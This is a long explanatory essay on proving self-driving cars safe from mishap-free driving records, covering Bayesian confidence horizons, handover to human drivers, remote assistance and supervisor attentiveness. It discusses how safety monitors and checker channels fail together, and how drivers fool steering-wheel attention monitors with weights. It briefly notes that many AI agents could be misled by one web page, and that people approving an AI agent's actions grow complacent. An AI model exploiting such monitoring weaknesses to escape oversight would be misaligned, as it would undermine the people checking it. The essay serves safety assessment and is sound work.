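### The zero-failure bound

Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of a mishap. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as p grows, and at some value of p it is down to 5%:

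(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A car with a mishap rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record over n miles. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the mishap rate.

The bound for 50,000 miles is 3 ÷ 50,000, or one mishap per 16,700 miles. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. The company's record therefore cannot rule out a car that crashes 30 times as often as people do. An average driver has a 91% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash, and a car that crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance.

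The 95% means that a car worse than the bound would have had a mishap in at least 95% of such trials. It is not the probability that this particular car is better than the bound, which also depends on what was known about the car's safety before the trial.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to deaths, which are much rarer than crashes. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Accepting 50% confidence, as carmakers sometimes do for components, would cut it to about 64 million miles. For injuries, 95% confidence would require about 4 million miles without an injury, a distance that a large test fleet can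 cover.

To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, a developer needs to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive.

In a December 2025 discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year estimate silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before anyone approved mass use. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be the mass use that the test was supposed to justify.

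### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. Developers usually know more, because they have run simulations, driven on closed tracks and verified the simpler safety software. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the driving record. An assessor assigns probabilities to the possible mishap rates before the trial (the "prior") and updates them afterwards (the "posterior").

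A complete prior gives a probability to every possible mishap rate, and nobody has the evidence for that. When the record contains few mishaps or none, the details of the prior can decide the result. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give an example of a prior that looks cautious but isn't. Under this prior, a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability between 0 and 1, so it would fail half the time on average. But a system that bad would almost certainly fail within its first few uses, so a handful of successes makes it very unlikely and confidence rises sharply.

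Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the mishap rate is below some figure. Many complete priors fit that statement. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the trial, and reports that value.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They assumed 90% prior confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver, measured in deaths per mile. Its developer would then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as the average driver.

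The figure of 69 million miles can be worked out from odds. A 90% prior that the car is very safe is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so a record with no deaths has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The worst case puts the remaining 10% on a car that is barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of dangerous car to detect. Over 69 million miles, such a car has a 47% chance of causing no death, while the very safe car has a 99% chance, which is 2.1 times as high.

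The method does not always reduce the testing required. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. A single death also raises the requirement sharply, because a car that is "at least 100 times safer" might be nearly perfect, and for such a car even one death would be extraordinary. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in a million billion miles. With that limit and 90% prior confidence, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death.

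### The confidence horizon

Few developers can drive even 69 million miles before launch. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask how likely a limited amount of further operation is to be free of mishaps, given the safe operation so far. This question is more modest and suits staged trials better.

Their method, which builds on Strigini and Povyakalo's, needs one number from the assessor, the prior probability P that the car has no dangerous fault. Only faults in the design of the self-driving functions count, so a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness doesn't. The assessor makes no claim about how often a fault, if there is one, causes mishaps.

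Let x be the chance that a faulty car would get through the trial without a mishap. Now consider future operation that is k times as long as the trial. The trial and the future together are k + 1 times as long as the trial alone, so a faulty car would get through both with probability xᵏ⁺¹. A fault-free car gets through anything. The overall chance of a clean trial is therefore P + (1 − P)x, and the chance of a clean trial followed by a clean future is P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean future for a car that has already had a clean trial:

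[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor tries every value from 0 to 1 and keeps the lowest result. The table shows this calculation for P = 0.9 and k = 5, which could mean a one-month trial followed by five months of further operation.

| Chance that a faulty car passes the trial (x) | Chance of a clean trial | Chance of a clean trial and future | Chance of a clean future after a clean trial |
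|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.902 | 0.949 |
| 0.69 | 0.969 | 0.911 | 0.940 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The lowest value is 0.94, at x = 0.69. A very bad car would probably have had a mishap during the trial, and a car with a very rare fault will probably get through the next five months as well. The worst case is a car between these two, which would pass the trial more often than not but could still have a mishap soon afterwards.

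Bishop and colleagues define the "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation that meets the required probability. With P = 0.9 and a requirement of 94%, the horizon is five times the amount of past operation. It lengthens as the clean record grows.

The formula also shows how much confidence 1,000 safe kilometres can justify. To be 90% confident in the next 1,000 kilometres, an assessor needs a prior P of about 0.67, but for the next 100 kilometres a P of about 0.1 is enough. Being 95% confident in 100 times the past distance takes a P of about 0.95, so the driving has added almost nothing to what the assessor believed at the start. A clean record is therefore much better evidence for a modest next step than for a huge one. If P is zero, the method guarantees nothing, however short the next step.

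### Growing the fleet

The horizon is measured in amount of operation, such as vehicle-months, so a bigger fleet uses it up faster. A company that has run a fleet of constant size for a year, with k = 5, can expect five more years of operation at the required confidence. If it had instead been adding cars at a steady rate since the start, the horizon would be much shorter in calendar time.

If cars are added at a steady rate, the number of cars grows in proportion to time t, so total operation grows in proportion to t². Total operation reaches k + 1 times its past amount when the calendar time has grown by a factor of √(k + 1). Subtracting the time already elapsed leaves a horizon of √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period. For k = 5 that is 1.45, so a year of clean operation supports about 17 more months instead of five years. The result is the same for any constant production rate.

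Faster growth is harder to justify. If a company doubles its fleet every six months, the same reasoning gives a horizon that levels off at about 15 months, because each new half-year contains as much driving as the whole record before it.

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon most. Bishop and colleagues describe a two-year pilot of five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine or a factory. At the end of the pilot, the horizon for those five vehicles is ten years at 95% confidence. If the operator then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. The operator can use such calculations to choose how fast to expand.

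They also work through an example with a small test fleet of ordinary cars. They assume that engineers are 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, and want at least a 90% chance of no mishap in the next step. Those figures give k = 3. One car drives for a month, which supports three more vehicle-months, so three cars drive in the second month. The total is then four vehicle-months, which supports 12 more, and the company runs nine cars in the third month. The fleet has now completed 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or about 4.3 more months with nine cars.

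This example treats a very low accident rate as zero. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, that approximation is reasonable for about the first 100 vehicle-months, over which cars with the assumed rate would have only a 1% chance of an accident. It would not be reasonable for a fleet of thousands.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

All of these results depend heavily on P, the confidence one could have had before the period of safe operation. Strigini stresses this dependence. Yet P is the number with the least direct evidence.

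An assessor could in principle estimate P from the share of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous fault. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such evidence is not widely available. Expert judgement is a doubtful substitute. They note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in safety-critical software sees few products in a career and rarely learns the true failure rate of the good ones.

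Engineers have sometimes been badly wrong, even after expensive development and checking. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control software of the first Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Even a small doubt can outweigh a very strong safety claim. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a new aircraft whose makers argue that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. An assessor is 90% confident that the argument is correct and knows nothing about the risk if it is wrong. The upper bound on the chance of a mishap on the first flight is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten. Safe flights gradually lower this bound.

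A backup argument can lower the risk bound even before the first flight. If the makers can also show that the risk is at most one in 1,000 even when their main argument fails, the last term becomes 0.1 × 0.001 and the bound falls to about one in 10,000. At this stage, adding a modest claim that is almost certainly true can reduce the bound far more than strengthening a claim that may be false.

### Koopman's objection

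In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on self-driving car safety, criticised developers who use an initial run without mishaps to argue that further testing is safe enough. He argued that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and that starting from a probability that the system is perfect does not solve the problem. He made the same objection to phased releases of software updates, in which a company tries a new version on a few cars and expands the release if nothing goes wrong.

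The test-fleet example partly supports him. The 90% guarantee applies only from the second month, once the cars have a clean record. In the first month the guarantee is only the prior 80%, so the chance of a mishap that month could be as high as one in five. The people who share the road with the car have not agreed to that risk. A safety driver would reduce it, but the example does not include one.

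A 20% chance of a mishap is tolerable if the mishap is a scraped bumper, but not if it is a death. The formula is the same for both, and whoever authorises the trial chooses the acceptable probability. Bishop and colleagues argue that gradual deployment is the only sure way to build up evidence of sufficient safety. They also argue that their method lets a decision maker see and limit the risk at each step, though they do not claim that the risk is zero.

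Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case. The developer must make the case for the next stage before that stage begins, then use operation to check and improve the case. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman and others that tracks "lagging indicators", such as accidents, alongside "leading indicators", such as near misses, which may give warning before anyone is hurt. The American safety standard UL 4600 similarly includes a safety case that developers update from experience.

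A failure that causes no harm counts differently in a mileage record and in a safety case. Suppose a test car fails to recognise a person on crutches who is standing well clear of the road. The mileage record shows another safe mile, but in a safety case that includes the claim that the car recognises pedestrians with walking aids, the failure is a counterexample, and the developer has to explain or fix it before continuing. Such failures are likely to be much more common than collisions, so a developer can learn from them sooner.

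A drawback of a safety case is that it does not produce a simple number. Koopman (2025) wants more than a low average risk, and in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* proposes treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy. For example, a car that halved deaths among passengers while doubling them among a smaller number of pedestrians might improve the average and still be unacceptable.

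The two positions overlap because P has to come from the same kind of evidence as a safety case. A developer with a poor safety case cannot justify a high P, and with a low P the formula allows only small steps. Koopman's approach seems better for deciding whether to start a trial. Once the trial has started, the confidence horizon is useful for deciding how fast to expand it and for showing when a company claims more than its record supports.

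### What the authors concede

Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of zero faults is plausible for simple safety systems in controlled places, such as a mine or a factory, but not for a consumer car in ordinary traffic. For such a car, an assessor can use a small maximum mishap rate in place of zero, but the predicted rate can then never fall below that maximum. If the assessor starts with a maximum of one mishap in 1,000 trips, even a billion safe trips will leave the predicted rate at one in 1,000, which is far too pessimistic. The developer needs other evidence, such as further simulation or verification, to justify a lower figure.

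A single mishap also invalidates the argument, since it proves the car was not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for near-perfect design fails, its makers normally withdraw it, look for the cause, and build a new argument. This reaction makes sense early on, when a good car should have no mishaps, but even an acceptable car will eventually have one. If the target is one mishap in 100 million kilometres, a car that exactly meets it has about a 10% chance of a mishap within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million.

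Bishop and colleagues admit that their method is inadequate at that point, because it cannot distinguish an acceptable car that had early bad luck from a worse car that had been lucky until then. Ordinary statistics can measure the mishap rate directly once the fleet has driven far enough to have many mishaps, but in the period before that, neither method is adequate.

### When the car or the city changes

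The calculations so far assume that nothing changes. Koopman (2025) lists this assumption among the calculations' weaknesses in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, since software updates may come as often as every week. Strigini agrees that the assumption is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even when every past mile counts is certainly too strong.

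Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to give old miles partial credit after a change, since discarding them all would waste evidence and counting them in full would be reckless. They considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver there. The company now wants to make the same claim in another city. It needs no new miles if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

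The last figure is more than twice the distance needed in the first city because the assessor began there with strong direct evidence that the car was extremely safe. In the second city, the assessor has only an 80% belief that the car is no worse than before. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that the car is nearly perfect in the old city and too dangerous in the new one. No amount of driving in the old city can rule that out. The same calculation applies to new software, so a 1% doubt about whether an update made the car worse would also require 19 million miles of driving.

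*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more encouraging example on a smaller scale. A car has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The example counts driving scenarios instead of miles, and the aim is to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. Hazardous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Unlike in the two-city case, the assessor also has 80% direct prior confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most one in 10,000.

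With 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 earlier safe winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. These replace about 120 new summer scenarios, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. A much longer winter record would add little.

This is a sensible way to give old evidence partial credit, but the result depends on the 90% judgement. The paper leaves software updates to future work, as well as a method for calculating that figure from weather and traffic data. A regulator could at least require a company to state how confident it is that a change did no harm, then work out how much new testing that confidence implies.

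### Clustered mishaps and coarse records

Mishaps may also come in clusters. A car might drive well for months in dry weather and then make several mistakes in one storm.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how confidence should change when an assessor doubts that successive runs are independent. If confidence was too low before the trial, further success can eventually reduce it, because a very long series of successes may mean that conditions have stayed unusually easy. In some cases, a record with a few failures can justify more confidence than a perfect one. AI agents built on the same model could have a similar problem if one misleading web page affected many of them at once.

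What a period of safe operation can prove also depends on the quality of the log. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records that the monitor failed but not which mistake it made.

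Until a failure occurs, the required amount of testing is the same whether or not the log records the type of failure. After one failure, knowing the type can greatly change how much more testing is needed. In one example, an assessor who knows the type needs about 1,000 times as much further safe operation to regain 95% confidence as an assessor with the coarse log. With weaker prior knowledge, no amount is enough. This is because the assessor may have believed that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two mistakes. Seeing that mistake even once is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good, whereas an unspecified failure is much weaker evidence.

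An assessor with a coarse log can therefore follow a conservative method correctly and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every type of failure that might have occurred and using the lowest confidence. This is safe, but it can be so pessimistic that the record becomes useless. Developers would do better to log the type of each failure from the start of the trial, since they may not be able to reconstruct it later.

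## How control is switched and watched, and how well people do it

A supervised trial's safety record depends on the supervisor as well as the car. To judge it, an assessor needs to know how control passes between the two and how often supervisors fail to take over when they should.

### Handing control to a human

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour while its driver watches a film. Roadworks ahead have covered the lane markings, so that stretch is outside the car's operating domain. The handover starts when the software detects this limit, and the car then issues a takeover request, which may be a sound, an on-screen message or a vibration.

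The time budget is the time left before the car reaches the limit at its current speed. If the roadworks are 240 metres away when the request sounds, the driver has 8.6 seconds to look up, work out what is happening and start driving. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. Before it releases control, it needs confirmation that the driver has taken over, such as a button press or a firm movement of the wheel. If no confirmation comes, it should stop.

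*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this process. It divides the time budget into the takeover time, which the driver needs to regain control, and a buffer for dealing with the hazard. Some researchers end the takeover time when the driver's hands reach the wheel, but Liang and colleagues end it at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The later endpoint is more informative because a startled driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation.

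Drivers in these studies took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the time budgets that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds after that. At the roadworks, a driver who took 2.65 seconds would start to steer after 74 metres and have 166 metres left to change lanes.

Giving drivers more time to take over is not always better, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. One study found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable at 100 to 130. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, though older people in one study preferred 45 seconds over 15.

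Cars on the road may give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that exceeded their abilities and made them drift out of their lanes. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in that time, so only a driver who was already watching the road could have kept the car in its lane.

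A safety driver in a test car often gets no request to take over. The most dangerous failures are likely to be those the software does not detect, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. The driver then has to notice the problem as well as respond to it.

### Returning control to the machine

A driver should be able to take control at any moment, but the automation should engage only under the conditions it was designed for. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car should prevent its automation from engaging outside this operating domain, because drivers cannot reliably enforce the limits themselves. For example, they do not know how faded the lane markings can be before the cameras stop detecting them.

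The software also has to start from the present situation, not an old plan. A poorly designed start-up procedure once caused an automated test truck to hit a barrier with a safety driver aboard. Finally, the car has to show clearly when it has taken over, or the driver may let go of the wheel while the automation is still off.

Engineers call it "mode confusion" when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. In June 1995, for example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, about 34 hours earlier. The GPS unit had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, which ignores drift from wind and current, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates.

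The unit displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, but the officers did not realise that the mode had changed. They kept checking the ship's position on a display that showed it on course. They needed a second source or an alarm they could not miss, because checking the same display more often would not have helped.

Cars can cause similar confusion if it is unclear what they can and can't do. Koopman suggests that a car that stops automatically at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. The driver of the second car knows who is responsible at every light.

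### Stopping without help

A car that cannot hand over to a person has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Some risk remains, and the safest available stop depends on where the car is and what still works. A car with one failed camera might drive slowly to the next lay-by, while one that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop in its lane. *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a set of slides from the Bavarian business association vbw, uses "fail degraded" for a system that can keep operating safely for a set time after a failure, until it reaches the minimal risk condition.

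Even a stationary car can cause harm. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco met a fire engine on a street where a garbage truck was blocking one lane. The robotaxi pulled over but left too little room, and the fire engine couldn't pass until the garbage truck's driver moved the truck. City officials wrote that the incident slowed the response to a fire that injured people and damaged property.

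Engineers usually divide the job of driving and stopping safely among several parts of the system. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a four-part design proposed by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. The primary system drives, a monitoring system checks it, a fallback system can bring the car to safety, and a decision system selects which system's commands reach the wheels. Many engineers call this "doer/checker/fallback".

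Suppose the doer plans to overtake a parked van, and the checker finds that the planned path would pass too close to a cyclist. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the selector can then reject the plan or switch to the fallback channel, which might brake and stop behind the van. The checker can be simpler than the doer because checking that one path is clear is easier than finding a good path through traffic.

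The Autonomous, an industry group, compared designs for highly automated cars and found that the most suitable ones shared this pattern, according to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024). The group considered making the parts sufficiently independent a key challenge. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous error in one situation in 1,000, and the checker misses one error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million situations. But if one-tenth of the doer's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as glare on a camera that both use, a dangerous plan gets through about once in 10,000 situations, or about 100 times as often.

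The selector also has to switch at the right time. If it switches too early, the car will often brake for no reason, and if it switches too late, the fallback may have no safe path left. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a design in which several channels each plan a path and the software tests every path against every channel's picture of the surroundings. An arbiter picks the preferred channel if its path is safe and comfortable enough. If no channel offers a safe path, the arbiter starts the emergency manoeuvre at or close to the last moment at which it can still work. Waiting this long avoids unnecessary stops, but an error in estimating that moment could make the manoeuvre start too late.

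### Advice and driving from a distance

Remote staff can help a car that has stopped or become stuck. Waymo says its remote assistants give advice and do not steer (Business Day, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). The car contacts an assistant when a situation is ambiguous and usually gets an answer within seconds. It keeps making its own decisions while it waits and can reject the advice. A separate team in the United States can move a stopped car forward at 3 kilometres an hour to clear a lane, though Waymo said in February 2026 that the team had done so only in training.

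Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. An early trial partly tests that ability, so the company cannot rely on it to keep people safe and still needs someone to watch all the time.

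Little is known about how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies 14 questions in February 2026, and none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Cruise had earlier confirmed that its robotaxis needed human assistance about every 4 to 5 miles, according to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*.

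A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did. At Cruise's rate, a robotaxi averaging 12 miles an hour would request help about every 22 minutes. With 3,000 such cars on the road, 70 assistants would receive about 130 requests a minute and have roughly half a minute for each. They could keep up only if nearly every question were very simple or many of the cars were parked.

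Remote driving is much harder than remote advice. A remote driver sees the road late and through cameras, cannot feel the road surface and may not hear a siren. At 50 kilometres an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds puts the car about 4 metres ahead of where the driver sees it. The connection may also fail when the driver needs it most. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that a remote operator's awareness of a situation differs significantly from that of a driver in the car, and that industry standards should treat remote operation as a separate role.

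When one person watches several vehicles, more than one may also need attention at once. Suppose an employee supervises ten grocery robots from a desk, and each needs attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need attention at once about 0.4% of the time, or two minutes in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable for robots that can stop and wait on a pavement, but not for vehicles that need someone to steer them immediately.

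### How quickly and how well people take over

Liang and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) covering 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were absorbed in a demanding task. One study found that older drivers took longer, while another found no significant difference by age.

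The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, and many of them would not be able to avoid a hazard if the car allowed only the average time. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but one study found that drivers still understood the situation poorly with that much warning.

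Drivers also take over sooner when they have less time, but they tend to overreact. With more time, they take over more slowly and steadily. A fast average takeover time may therefore reflect fright rather than skill.

Drivers responded faster in data from four vehicle manufacturers, taking over in 1.14 seconds on average across 1,143 reported cases. Company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably professionals already watching the road, so their task differed from that of someone who must first stop watching a film. The data also cover cases where drivers took over, so they provide little evidence about cases where a driver should have taken over but did not.

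In two driving-simulator experiments reported in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024), drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over from the automated system to settle their speed and stop weaving. Their heart rate and skin conductance, which are signs of stress, took longer to settle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers between 220 and 280 metres in eight to ten seconds. A driver who responds within three seconds may therefore still be driving badly when the car reaches the hazard.

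In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) separately recorded the reaction, control and recovery phases of every takeover. Each of the 40 drivers faced four simulated emergencies, with 3 or 5 seconds of warning and light or heavy traffic.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score the quality of a takeover. One common measure is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, with a longer time considered safer. But a driver can lengthen it by braking violently, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. A trial that reports only one score could therefore make poor takeovers look good.

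### How attention fades

Takeover experiments mostly measure how people respond to a signal, but supervisors of test vehicles have to stay attentive when there is no signal, sometimes for hours. McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain in *Underload on the Road* that a person supervising partial automation on a motorway has very little to do. During this "underload", attention declines and the person becomes less able to respond to danger.

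Researchers have observed this decline outside simulators. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a study of drivers in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, with and without Level 2 automation. Vigilance fell further with the automation on, by an amount that varied considerably between the cars, so the design of the system seems to matter as well as human nature. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity, found greater fatigue and underload in Level 3 driving.

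In 2012 and 2013, before its car project became Waymo, Google ran a trial of an early system that drove within a motorway lane and needed constant supervision. The participants were employees from outside the project who had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that some used their phones extensively and some fell asleep for long periods. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

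The cameras recorded incautious behaviour in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes. Longer sessions allow more time for a lapse, which explains part of the difference. But if lapses occurred at a constant rate, the long sessions would have to be about nine times as long as the short ones to produce these figures. More probably, people became less careful as a session went on. Google did not assign session lengths at random, so employees who took long drives may also have differed from the others.

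This experience helped persuade the company to aim for driverless (Level 4) cars, but it still needed people to supervise them during testing.

### Monitoring the supervisor

A driver-monitoring system uses sensors to judge whether the driver is paying attention, and sounds an alert if not. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, and some drivers have fooled them by attaching a weight or other object to it. Cameras can follow a driver's eyes, but sunglasses may block the view, and a driver looking at a phone held above the wheel can appear to be watching the road.

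Gaze is also only a partial guide to attention, because someone can look at the road while thinking about something else. The preface on driver monitoring describes a test of four algorithms that used eye movements and vehicle data to detect distraction. The algorithms identified the driver's state correctly about 50% of the time when there was no distraction, and one algorithm's accuracy fell to 30% when distraction was high. Alerts based on such a system would often be wrong, so people would tend to ignore them.

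Good messages may still help. A study that recorded the brain activity of drivers using partial automation, *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, reached the cautious conclusion in its title. Messages about traffic give a driver something relevant to think about, whereas an alarm sounds after attention has lapsed. Evidence that such messages work does not show that an alarm would bring back a distracted driver's attention in time.

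Koopman argues that the car must also act on what the monitor detects. If the driver does not respond to an alert, the car should drive more cautiously and eventually stop in a suitable place. He notes that a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds, while a driver who has tuned out may need tens of seconds to understand the situation, in which case an alert that sounds when the danger appears would come too late.

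In addition to monitoring its professional test drivers, Waymo has them rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. A rating of 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher is a cue to consider an extra break. Waymo also recommends shift schedules that reduce fatigue and in-car activities that keep drivers engaged. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show how many dangerous failures the drivers still miss.

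### Why supervision can get harder as the car improves

It seems natural to relax supervision as a car gets better. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this can be a serious mistake. They treat the car and its supervisor as one system. A dangerous failure of the car leads to a mishap only if the supervisor does not deal with it, so the rate of such mishaps is:

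rate of dangerous failures × chance that the supervisor fails to deal with one

The two numbers are connected because people stop expecting failures that rarely happen, so improving the car does not necessarily make the trial safer. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If the car has instead stopped correctly 999 times in a row, the driver will probably not be ready when it fails at the next sign.

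The table below uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a test programme. A "dangerous failure" is one that would cause a crash unless the safety driver intervened. Each row describes a car that fails one-tenth as often as the car in the row above.

| Dangerous failures per 100,000 miles | Chance that the driver misses one | Crashes per 100,000 miles | Successful takeovers per 100,000 miles |
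|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 999 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

From the first row to the third, the car's failure rate falls by a factor of 100, but the crash rate triples. The crash rate rises whenever the chance of a miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. From the first row to the second, the failure rate falls by a factor of 10 but the chance of a miss grows by a factor of 20, so the crash rate doubles.

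The increase cannot continue forever, because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures. Once a driver misses more than one failure in ten, making the car ten times more reliable must reduce the crash rate, even if the driver then stops watching altogether. The potential for harm is greatest earlier, when an attentive driver is compensating for a car that still fails fairly often.

Koopman and Osyk call the dangerous middle period the "valley of degraded supervision". An average American driving alone has about 0.19 reported crashes per 100,000 miles. Even with a safety driver, the cars in the first four rows of the table all crash more often than that. Only the last car has a lower rate, at 0.08.

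The company might not notice it has entered the valley. From the first row to the third, successful takeovers fall from 999 to 7 per 100,000 miles, which looks like excellent progress. Crashes rise only from one to three, which could easily be chance in a trial of that length. A manager who cut training or lengthened shifts because takeovers had fallen would be doing so at the worst time.

Favaro and colleagues similarly warn about industry guidance under which drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. A late-stage car may behave more predictably, but its driver also has less to do. People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one could face the same problem after hundreds of harmless requests.

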